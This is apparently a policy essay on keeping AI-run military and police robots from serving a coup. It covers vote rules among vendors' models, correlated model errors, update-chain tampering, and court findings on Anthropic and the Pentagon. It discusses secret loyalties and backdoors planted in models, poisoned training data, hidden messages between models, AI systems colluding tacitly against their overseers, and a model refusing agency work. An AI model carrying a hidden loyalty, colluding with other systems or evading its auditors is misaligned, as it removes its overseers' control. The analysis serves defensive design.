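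Stronger models may well do better, though judging an order is far harder than choosing a number. A fixed program that counts signed votes avoids the problem with few drawbacks. The systems would have to answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular unit may use force in a particular street during the next ten minutes. deVadoss and Artzt similarly suggest reducing models' outputs to a small set of commands that a program can compare.

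### Speed in combat

Computers in the same vehicle can agree very quickly. A wrong command to the Space Shuttle's control surfaces could break the vehicle apart in as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds, according to *Space Shuttle Avionics System*. Manual switching to a standby system was too slow, so synchronised computers sent their commands in parallel to actuators that combined them. The computers made 500 cross-checks a second, according to IBM's *The Space Shuttle program*.

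Large AI models in separate data centres would take much longer to agree. In many protocols, one machine proposes a decision for the others to confirm, and a corrupt proposer can force them to start again. Jo (2025) notes in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that repeated rounds are especially slow with language models, because each response takes so long. The number of messages also rises steeply as a system tolerates more traitors. Lamport and colleagues' formula gives up to 6 messages for four generals and one traitor, but up to 120 for seven generals and two.

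Jamming may be a bigger problem than delay. If a drone needs approval from two distant systems, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its radio link. Letting the drone act without approval when the link is down would remove the protection, since a plotter could cut the link himself.

A state could reduce both problems by having the three systems approve an area, a period and a type of target before a mission. The drone would then act alone within those limits. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a way to decide when the drone should stop and ask again. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to reverse, and the drone pauses for a human to reauthorise it once its total reaches a budget. The formation as a whole also has a budget. In the paper's hypothetical mission, each of eight drones has a budget of 5 but the formation's is 25, so the formation could reach its limit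 before any single drone did.

A state could adapt this by also requiring other vendors' systems to approve further action. The budget would have to be enforced outside the AI model, because a subverted model could ignore it or give its own actions low scores.

### Partition abroad, agreement at home

These considerations suggest a hybrid. Abroad, where communications are unreliable and seconds matter, functions would be divided among the vendors, and each vendor's machines would act on their own. At home, any use of force would need approval from two of the three systems. Forethought tentatively proposes a stricter rule, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home. A state could combine the ban with the agreement rule by requiring approval from two systems for any force the ban still allowed.

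The hybrid needs a way to tell whether a weapon is at home or abroad. A false signal could fool a drone that relied on satellite positioning, so it would be safer to lock every weapon by default. When a unit deployed, two of the three systems would unlock its weapons for a set region and period, and the weapons would lock again when the unit left the region or the period ended. Forces sent abroad can turn back towards the capital, as Wagner's did in 2023, and robots that did the same should have their weapons locked before they arrived.

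Requiring agreement is harder in home defence, because an incoming missile leaves no time for a vote. An exception for national emergencies would be useless, because plotters often declare one. A narrower exception could cover only certain types of target, such as missiles and unmanned aircraft, so it would not help anyone disperse a crowd.

Requiring two of three systems to agree is also better for resisting a coup than requiring all three. If all three had to agree, a subverted system could block any action against its own vendor's machines. With a two-of-three rule, the two honest systems could authorise the other forces to fight. Those forces would have the advantage only if the weapon locks held, since a plotter who had removed the locks from his own machines could act without a vote.

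### Police work

Police robots need a more varied scheme than military drones, because most police work is harmless and some of it is urgent. The example country might divide it like this:

| Police function | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Traffic, patrols and emergency calls | Partition by district |
| Cameras and criminal records | Partition, with another vendor's system auditing searches |
| Ordinary arrests | One system and a human officer |
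| Mass arrests, or the arrest of a legislator, judge or election official | Two of three systems and a human officer |
| Non-lethal force against a crowd, or any force against other robots | Two of three systems and a human officer |
| Lethal force against a person | All three systems and a human officer |

Records are an exception to the idea that sensitive functions should require agreement. Systems that judge the same request usually need to see the same data, so each would hold information a plotter could use to find opponents. Yin and colleagues warn that copying a service across several machines protects it against wrong answers but makes leaks more likely, because an attacker only needs to break into the weakest copy. With the earlier figures, the chance that at least one of three systems is subverted is 14.3%, compared with 5% for a single system.

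Lethal force has the strictest rule because a majority can be wrong. deVadoss and Artzt describe a self-driving car that drives on because four of its five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, while one identifies it as a person. They present this as a vote correcting a mistake, but the same rule would be too risky for deciding whether a robot shoots. Under the stricter rule, a subverted system could block lethal force, but the robots could still use barriers and non-lethal force, and human officers could still act.

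A command to stop all the robots should also require two systems to agree, because a plotter could use it, like the remote off-switch, to disable the forces opposing him.

If the president orders the robots to clear the crowd outside parliament and two of the systems refuse, he might then order 300 separate arrests for obstructing traffic, each of which needs only one system and one officer. A limit on the number of arrests in an area, modelled on Sahoo's budget for a formation, would send the later ones to all three systems. He might also try to reclassify the protest as a traffic matter. The legislature should therefore define the categories, and changing them in the robots' locks should require someone outside the interior ministry.

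## How independent models from different developers are

The earlier calculations for three AI systems gave each one a 5% chance of serving a plotter, and assumed that if one was subverted, the others were no more likely to be subverted too. That assumption holds only if the systems are independent, meaning that no single cause could make two of them fail or turn against the state. Having different developers does not guarantee independence. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

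Statisticians use a weaker definition, under which two failures are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Two drones' failures could meet that definition through years of testing even if both drones contain the same dormant backdoor.

### What different brands can share

| What the developers share | How it could cause the same accident | How a plotter could use it |
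|---|---|---|
| Training data, such as the same public web pages | Every model learns the same misconception | Plant poisoned documents where every developer will collect them |
| A rival's outputs, used as training examples | One model copies another's mistakes | Hope that a loyalty planted in the first model passes to the second |
| Open-source software | One bug affects every system | Hide a backdoor in the software |
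| Chips | One design flaw affects every system | Build in a way to disable them |
| A cloud host | One outage stops every system | Copy or replace the weights, or cut off service |

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists shared training data, a common architectural lineage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as hidden sources of dependence between models. Even models with none of these links may share an update channel or the state's command software, and they could coordinate deliberately.

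Buyers may not be able to see the links between models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Even researchers who study model diversity can rely on one supplier for most of their access to models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and reached 29 of them through a single intermediary, OpenRouter.

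### What a small common cause does to the numbers

Suppose one tenth of each system's 5% risk comes from a cause that all three share, such as a poisoned data source. That cause has a 0.5% chance of subverting all three at once. If it does not occur, each system still has a separate risk of about 4.52%, which keeps its total at 5%. The chance that a plotter controls all three is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452³ ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.51%.

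Without the shared cause it was 0.0125%, so the shared tenth makes it some forty times higher.

| Part of each system's 5% risk that is shared | At least one subverted | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 0.73% | 0.0125% |
| One hundredth | 14.2% | 0.76% | 0.06% |
| One tenth | 13.4% | 1.09% | 0.51% |
| Half | 9.8% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A rule requiring all three systems to agree loses the most protection when the systems share a cause of failure. With no shared cause, it is 58 times harder to hijack than a two-of-three rule, but with one tenth of the risk shared, it is only about twice as hard. Adding a fourth system would barely help, because the 0.5% chance of a shared failure remains however many systems share the cause.

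When a force is partitioned among several systems, linked risks slightly lower the chance that a plotter hijacks at least one system but raise the chance that he hijacks them all. About one hijacking in 26 would take the whole force, compared with one in 1,100 if the risks were independent.

The one-tenth figure is invented, and testing may never supply a real one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software has to be extremely reliable. They also found the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence too weak. A state should therefore assume that some of the risk is shared.

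### Programs written separately

Engineers tried to make software versions independent of one another long before language models existed. In a method called N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same requirements, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson suspected that the teams would make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

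Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and checked the results against a trusted reference version.

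Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if the failures had been independent. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and all the common faults examined at that stage involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of zero or of 180 degrees.

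The experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might work less well than the theory predicted, but they did not conclude that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

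Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake when asked about the smallest circle that could contain three points. They used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. In more than half of the pairs where programs from different agent systems both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

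Voting still helped, since three programs deciding by majority failed on 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a buyer who could identify one of those would not need a vote.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs written by different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

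Shared requirements can also cause models from different developers to fail in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced a few of the agents' shared failures to an ambiguity in the requirements document that Knight and Leveson had used. Knight and Leveson had not blamed the document, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. If the example country's interior ministry gave all three vendors the same vague definition of an unlawful assembly, they might build in the same misreading even if all of them were honest.

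### Shared errors in language models

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so researchers measure how often models agree when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues used a public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions that 71 models had answered. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random among them would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

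Pairs of models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs in which both models were accurate, even if they came from different companies and used different architectures. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models and counted only agreement beyond what chance would produce given the models' accuracy. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions did not explain much of the trend.

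Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 such pairs, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

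Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's models. On 300 pairs from a dataset built for safety training, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

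Stronger models can have more correlated errors and still fail together less often. Based on the figures from the 400 pairs, two of these three models would both be wrong on about 5% of them. The open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested had a correlation of only 0.20 but were right 66% of the time, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper, assumes that progress in AI removes each model's individual errors faster than the errors that all models share. If so, joint failures become rarer, but voting helps less and less.

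Other recent results point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.
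- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest.
- In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and human readers selected sentences from documents. Agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026.

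The legal result matters most for riot-control robots that must judge whether an order is lawful. If three vendors' systems misread an emergency decree in the same way, a vote among them will not reveal the mistake.

These studies probably overstate how much the strongest models share real errors, because some of the answer keys are wrong. Physicists and other experts who checked the results in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributed 63% of the apparent errors they audited to the benchmarks. When a key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are counted as making the same error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example in which the key is B and all four models answered D. The study of small models found that faulty keys were not the main source of those models' shared errors. But a model that is right 92% of the time makes so few errors that a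 few faulty keys could account for a large part of them.

### Shared mistakes and deliberate subversion

These correlations cannot be used directly in the table of hijacking risks, because they describe unplanned mistakes and the table's 5% is the chance that a plotter controls a system. An insider at vendor A's developer who trains a secret loyalty into its model gains no access to vendor B's model, even if the two models often miss the same exam questions.

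Two models that make very different mistakes could still share a backdoor if both developers used the same poisoned component. The backdoor might stay inactive until it received a particular signal, so ordinary tests would not find it.

To find deliberate subversion, a state would need to audit each model for hidden behaviours and record who supplied its data, software and computing power. Comparing models' exam scores would not replace either step. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models did not admit to when asked. How easily auditors found a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model.

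Shared mistakes can still help a plotter who has not subverted any of the models. He could test forged decrees and doctored videos on one developer's model until something fooled it, then expect the same forgery to fool the others. Under a rule that requires the systems to agree, three honest systems might all approve his order.

Shared blind spots could also weaken the audits that rival developers' models are supposed to perform on one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers and found that each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Grading exam answers is very different from detecting a secret loyalty, but if the auditing model shares a blind spot with the model it audits, it could miss a loyalty hidden there.

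### Ways to buy more independence

The comparison of frontier judges suggests that buying from separate companies does little by itself to make models independent. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse either. They also say that making a model less similar to others without harming its capabilities is an open problem.

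Separate training data would probably help more, but it would also weaken the models. Goel and colleagues credit much of the progress in AI to training on more data, so a state that divided the world's public text among three developers would probably get three weaker models. It could instead leave general training unchanged and separate only the military and police data, with each vendor collecting its own footage and hiring its own instructors to label it. The systems might then make different mistakes about crowds and weapons, but their mistakes about law would not become more varied.

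The state could also have a different office write each vendor's requirements. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications and compared them using formal mathematics, which let them find errors before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different notations, so only the wording was independent.

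Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence, but its effect on accuracy varies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight models.

| Judges | Equivalent independent judges, 400 pairs | Majority right, 400 pairs | Majority right, 300 safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
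| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three strongest models did best alone on the first task, but the mixed group did best on the safety task by a small margin. A state could use a weaker model to refer disputed orders to a human, without giving that model a full vote.

Another approach is to choose models that already behave differently. Tieman and Markou compared models by how well their answers compressed together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed jointly. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the measure mostly reflected how the text was put together. A buyer can use this measure without access to the models' weights. Across ten benchmarks, the pairs that differed most on it showed about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar pairs, though still more than unrelated models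 would. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a vote among them more reliable.

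## Software updates as a point of control

If a state picks three models because they behave differently, its comparison covers only the versions available at the time. Each developer will probably replace its model within a year or so, and the replacements may be more alike than the originals. One of them may also have a secret loyalty that its predecessor lacked. The systems' independence therefore depends partly on their update chains, meaning the people, keys and servers that deliver new weights, software or settings.

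### From training to activation

Suppose vendor A has a better model for the example country's riot-control robots. Its developer trains the new weights, and testers check them. Someone then signs the file by using a secret number, called a private key, to produce a short code, the signature. Each robot holds a matching public key, which it can use to confirm that the file has not changed since signing. A server sends out the file, and each robot checks the signature and stores the new version. The robots switch to it when they receive an activation command, perhaps days later.

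| Step | Who could act alone | What that person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An engineer with access to the training data or final weights | Plant a secret loyalty or a backdoor |
| Testing | The official who approves the results | Pass a model that failed, or hold back a good fix |
| Signing | Anyone with the private key | Make the robots accept a file that nobody tested |
| Distribution | The server's operator | Withhold a fix, or resend an old signed version with a known flaw |
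| Installation | A technician who can open the robot's software | Turn off the signature check or add another trusted key |
| Activation | Whoever can send the command | Switch every robot at once, at a chosen moment |

Most of these people need some help. A thief with the signing key still has to deliver the file, and a server operator who alters a file breaks its signature. But one person with access to both the key and the server could change every robot without taking part in training or testing. An insider who tampers with the training needs neither the key nor the server, because honest colleagues at the later steps will sign and deliver the tampered model.

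A robot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. A setting might set how confident the model must be before it classes an object as a weapon, and lowering that threshold from 95% to 60% would make it mistake more umbrellas for rifles. The model may read instructions before each task, including a list of officials whose orders it should follow, and someone with editing access could replace a name on the list. Connected data, such as watch lists and maps of restricted areas, determine whom the robots stop and where. Tool permissions control which actions the model can take, so a model that only summarises camera footage becomes far more dangerous once someone lets it send commands to armed robots.

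Operators have good reasons to edit these files every day, so the files are likely to get much less testing than new weights. The state or its integrator will usually control them. If one integrator manages the settings for all three vendors' systems, its staff can change how the whole force behaves, even if the models are independent of one another.

### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

In 2020 the American company SolarWinds sent its customers a compromised update to Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders had altered the software while SolarWinds was building it, so the company itself signed the tampered version. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and nobody disclosed it until December, about nine months after the first tampered release. SolarWinds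 told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed it. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Customers could thus use a valid signature to confirm where the update came from, but not whether it contained malicious code. The intruders also used only a small part of their access, which made them harder to notice. A coup plotter could likewise make little use of their access while waiting to act.

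On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American company whose software watches computers for signs of an attack, accidentally sent a defective update to customers' Windows machines. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million devices had crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

The defective file contained configuration data specifying what suspicious behaviour the program should look for. Customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but not on the configuration files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's checking software had a bug and passed the file. The company later promised to release such files in stages. Robots kept on an older AI model would have the same weakness if their settings still arrived through a shared channel.

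### What the courts found about Claude

In 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on the use of its models. The decision led to an unusually detailed public argument about who can change a military AI system. In a memorandum justifying it, Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

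In its *Order* (2026), issued on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked before or after the department received them or their updates. The judges had already noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which came with built-in safeguards against uses Anthropic considered harmful.

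Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could influence a model only before the department put it into operation. After that, the company said, it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and could not see how the department used the model. A fielded model was static, meaning it did not change by itself, and Anthropic could not push changes the department had not approved. The government had recently submitted a declaration from Michael listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. The brief disputed this, arguing that Anthropic's engineers could reach a fielded model only with the department's permission and under its supervision.

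When the appeals court heard the case on 19 May, the argument had moved towards what Anthropic might do before delivery. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch, because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

The appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security tasks, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority considered Anthropic's role in training and updating the model enough to support that fear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*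 (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. They held that the law did not require the government to show malice.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Steptoe likewise reports that she read the law as requiring malicious intent. Neither account mentions any disagreement over how updates work. (A summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a risk, which looks like a slip.)

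A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin had reached the opposite result in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the update process. Anthropic supplies a model to the department or to one of its main contractors. It cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it must train a complete replacement for each change. The department and outside cloud companies test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic does not run these tests, and the department decides when to deploy the new version.

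| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic change a model already in service? | No, and the government offered no evidence that it could | The government had dropped this claim |
| Could it tamper with a future version? | The department tests each version and decides when to deploy it | It trains the model and could in theory push updates, which is enough |
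| What did the refusals at an agency show? | The agency used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem | Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation |
| Does the law require malice? | Yes, under the law at issue there | No, under a different law |

The two courts disagreed more about the law, and about whether an open contract dispute made tampering more likely, than about the technology. Lin observed that many military software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing Anthropic with other developers leaves the Pentagon about as exposed to tampering by whoever trains the next version.

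The California findings indicate that nobody at Anthropic could have changed a fielded model overnight, at least under the arrangements that Lin described. They are less reassuring about testing, because Lin held only that the government had not shown its testing to be inadequate. Prompts that imitate ordinary tasks should reveal a model that refuses or performs badly, but probably not a dormant backdoor.

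Her findings also bear on whether a vendor can restrain a government. Anthropic's usage limits were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The government version of Claude had a tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company could only sue or decline to supply the next version.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026). The petition repeats all of the company's arguments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that such petitions rarely succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most, because one judge dissented and the California court disagreed. The court had not decided on the request as of late November 2026.

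### Keeping update chains separate

In the arrangement Lin described, the developer prepares an update and the customer decides whether to install it. A state with several vendors could make that division harder to bypass by requiring two signatures on every update, one from the developer and one from an independent testing office. An insider at the developer could then not install an update alone, and the testing office could not introduce its own changes. The office should not report to the ministry that commands the robots, or a president could order it to sign.

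Each vendor would also need its own signing keys and distribution servers. Otherwise, someone who stole one key or broke into one server could reach the whole force. The two-signature rule should cover instructions, tool permissions and important settings as well as weights. Operators could still change a short list of harmless settings themselves, such as patrol routes.

A single testing office could still block every vendor's fixes, through corruption or incompetence. Letting any two of three offices approve an update would reduce that risk, but three offices would cost more and would be worth having only if each used its own testing tools.

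Staggering update dates and holding some machines back limit the damage when a bad update gets through. Suppose three vendors each supply 1,000 of a country's 3,000 armed machines. Vendor A updates in January, B in February and C in March, and the cycle then repeats. In its month, each vendor updates 100 machines on day 1, 400 more on day 8 and 300 more on day 15. The remaining 200 stay one version behind. The table shows what happens if someone tampers with vendor A's January update. It uses the earlier formula for how much of the rest of the force has to resist.

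| Situation | Machines with the bad update | Share of the force | How much of the rest must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 3.3% | More than 3.4% |
| Day 8 | 500 | 16.7% | More than 20% |
| Day 15 | 800 | 26.7% | More than 36% |
| Vendor A updates everything at once | 1,000 | 33.3% | More than 50% |
| One shared chain updates all vendors at once | 3,000 | 100% | Nobody is left |

These limits hold only if the chains are separate. If vendors A and B used the same server and signing key, a plotter who controlled both could tamper with 1,600 machines by mid-February, and the other 1,400 could not match them even if they all resisted.

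The schedule works best against accidents like CrowdStrike's, which become obvious within minutes. It protects much less against a patient insider. In April, vendor A's 200 held-back machines would move up to the January version, and if the insider had also tampered with the April version, he would then control all 1,000 machines. Auditors would have had about three months to find the problem, whereas the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about nine. Holding some machines back for a year would have given auditors longer than that, but it would also leave those machines running year-old software.

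A president who controlled the testing office could exploit the ordinary update schedule. If he lost an election and still had ten weeks in office on 1 January, he could press each vendor for a more compliant model and have the new models installed on 2,100 of the 3,000 machines before his term ended. The legislature could forbid routine updates between an election and the inauguration. It would need to build that rule into the robots' update checks, because a president who refuses to leave office is unlikely to follow it voluntarily.

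### The cost of waiting

Delaying updates leaves known flaws in place. Once vendor A releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what it repaired. On the schedule above, 900 machines would remain exposed for the first week, 500 for the second, and 200 for most of the next three months. A hacker who acted on day 2 could take over 30% of the force, which is nearly as bad as a tampered update reaching all of vendor A's machines.

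The objection is strong for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the state should fix those faster. It could update all of vendor A's machines within a day, as long as B's and C's stayed unchanged that week. A malicious emergency fix would then reach only a third of the force. Plotters would try to pass off their changes as emergencies, so an emergency fix should still need both signatures and expire after a month unless it passes the full tests.

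The objection is weaker for new model weights. Urgent fixes will mostly concern ordinary software, such as the code that runs a robot's radio, and a better model can usually wait a few weeks. A state could therefore set two update schedules for each vendor, a fast one for ordinary software and a slow one for weights and instructions.

The hardest case is a flaw in a component that all three vendors use. Updating every machine on the same day would fix the flaw quickly, but would also compromise them all at once if a plotter had tampered with the repaired component. The state could update one vendor's machines each day and disconnect the others from outside networks until their turn came. This would leave it with fewer usable machines for two days, which might be tolerable in peacetime but probably not during a war.

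### Frozen models run by the state

A state could avoid developers' updates altogether by downloading an open-weight model, testing it and never changing it. The advantage comes from holding the weights, because no company could withdraw the model and the state's engineers could keep examining the same file for years as tests improved. Freezing a model does not add much by itself, since Anthropic's fielded models were also static between versions.

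But freezing a model preserves any secret loyalty that the tests missed. Attackers could also download an identical copy and search in private for images or orders that fool it. The state could fix such a weakness only by retraining the model, which would give its own engineers the same opportunity to tamper with it that an insider at the developer had.

Freezing also gives the state full control of the instructions, settings and permissions, so it protects against companies but not against a president. It would fit best in a force that the president does not command, such as the guard appointed by parliament in the three-command version of the example country. The guard's technicians would hold the only keys to its machines, and with a frozen model, neither a vendor nor the president would have a routine way to change them.

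## Collusion between AI systems

Separate developers and update chains would not protect a state if the vendors' systems colluded, meaning that they acted together against the interest of the people who rely on them to check one another. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues that lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and miscoordination.

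Collusion involves one system responding to another. It is easy to confuse with a shared error, such as several systems misreading a decree in the same way, or with a common command from a president to every vendor's robots. Investigators could tell a shared error from collusion by running each system alone on the same input. A shared error would appear again, whereas collusion should weaken or disappear without the partner. A common command should show up in the records of who gave orders.

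In explicit collusion, AI systems coordinate by exchanging messages. For example, vendor A's model might offer to ignore odd entries in vendor B's logs if B's model did the same for A's. Systems can also collude tacitly, without messages, when each predicts how the other will react. For example, A's and B's auditing models might each stop reporting faults in the other vendor's robots because their past reports were soon followed by reports against their own side. Blocking communication between the two models would prevent only explicit collusion, and perhaps not all of it, since models can hide messages in ordinary-looking output.

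### Pricing algorithms

The best evidence on tacit collusion comes from economists who let algorithms set prices in simulated markets. They compare the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran 1,000 sessions for each market design with pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that have earned high rewards. The programs could not communicate and had no prior knowledge of the market, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.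 Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but remained substantial with three or four.

That pattern of punishment matters because high prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programs also pushed prices up, even though they had no memory and so could not have punished anyone. Their own programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, so real firms might never see the effect.

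Language models can reach prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The copies could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers tested two wordings of the instructions with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Stressing profit brought profits close to a monopoly's. Adding a remark that lower prices usually sell more goods led to lower prices.

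They also rewound finished runs and replaced one model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose, so worrying about price wars partly caused the higher prices. The 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers use different kinds of pricing agent.

### Does mixing developers help?

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran the most direct test of collusion. In each run, four AI sellers competed for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Lee tried eleven combinations of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with 20 runs of each. A score of 0 means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned the monopoly profit. Where the table pairs a model with itself, that model ran all four sellers. Where it pairs two different models, each ran two sellers.

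| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| GPT | | | | −0.15 |

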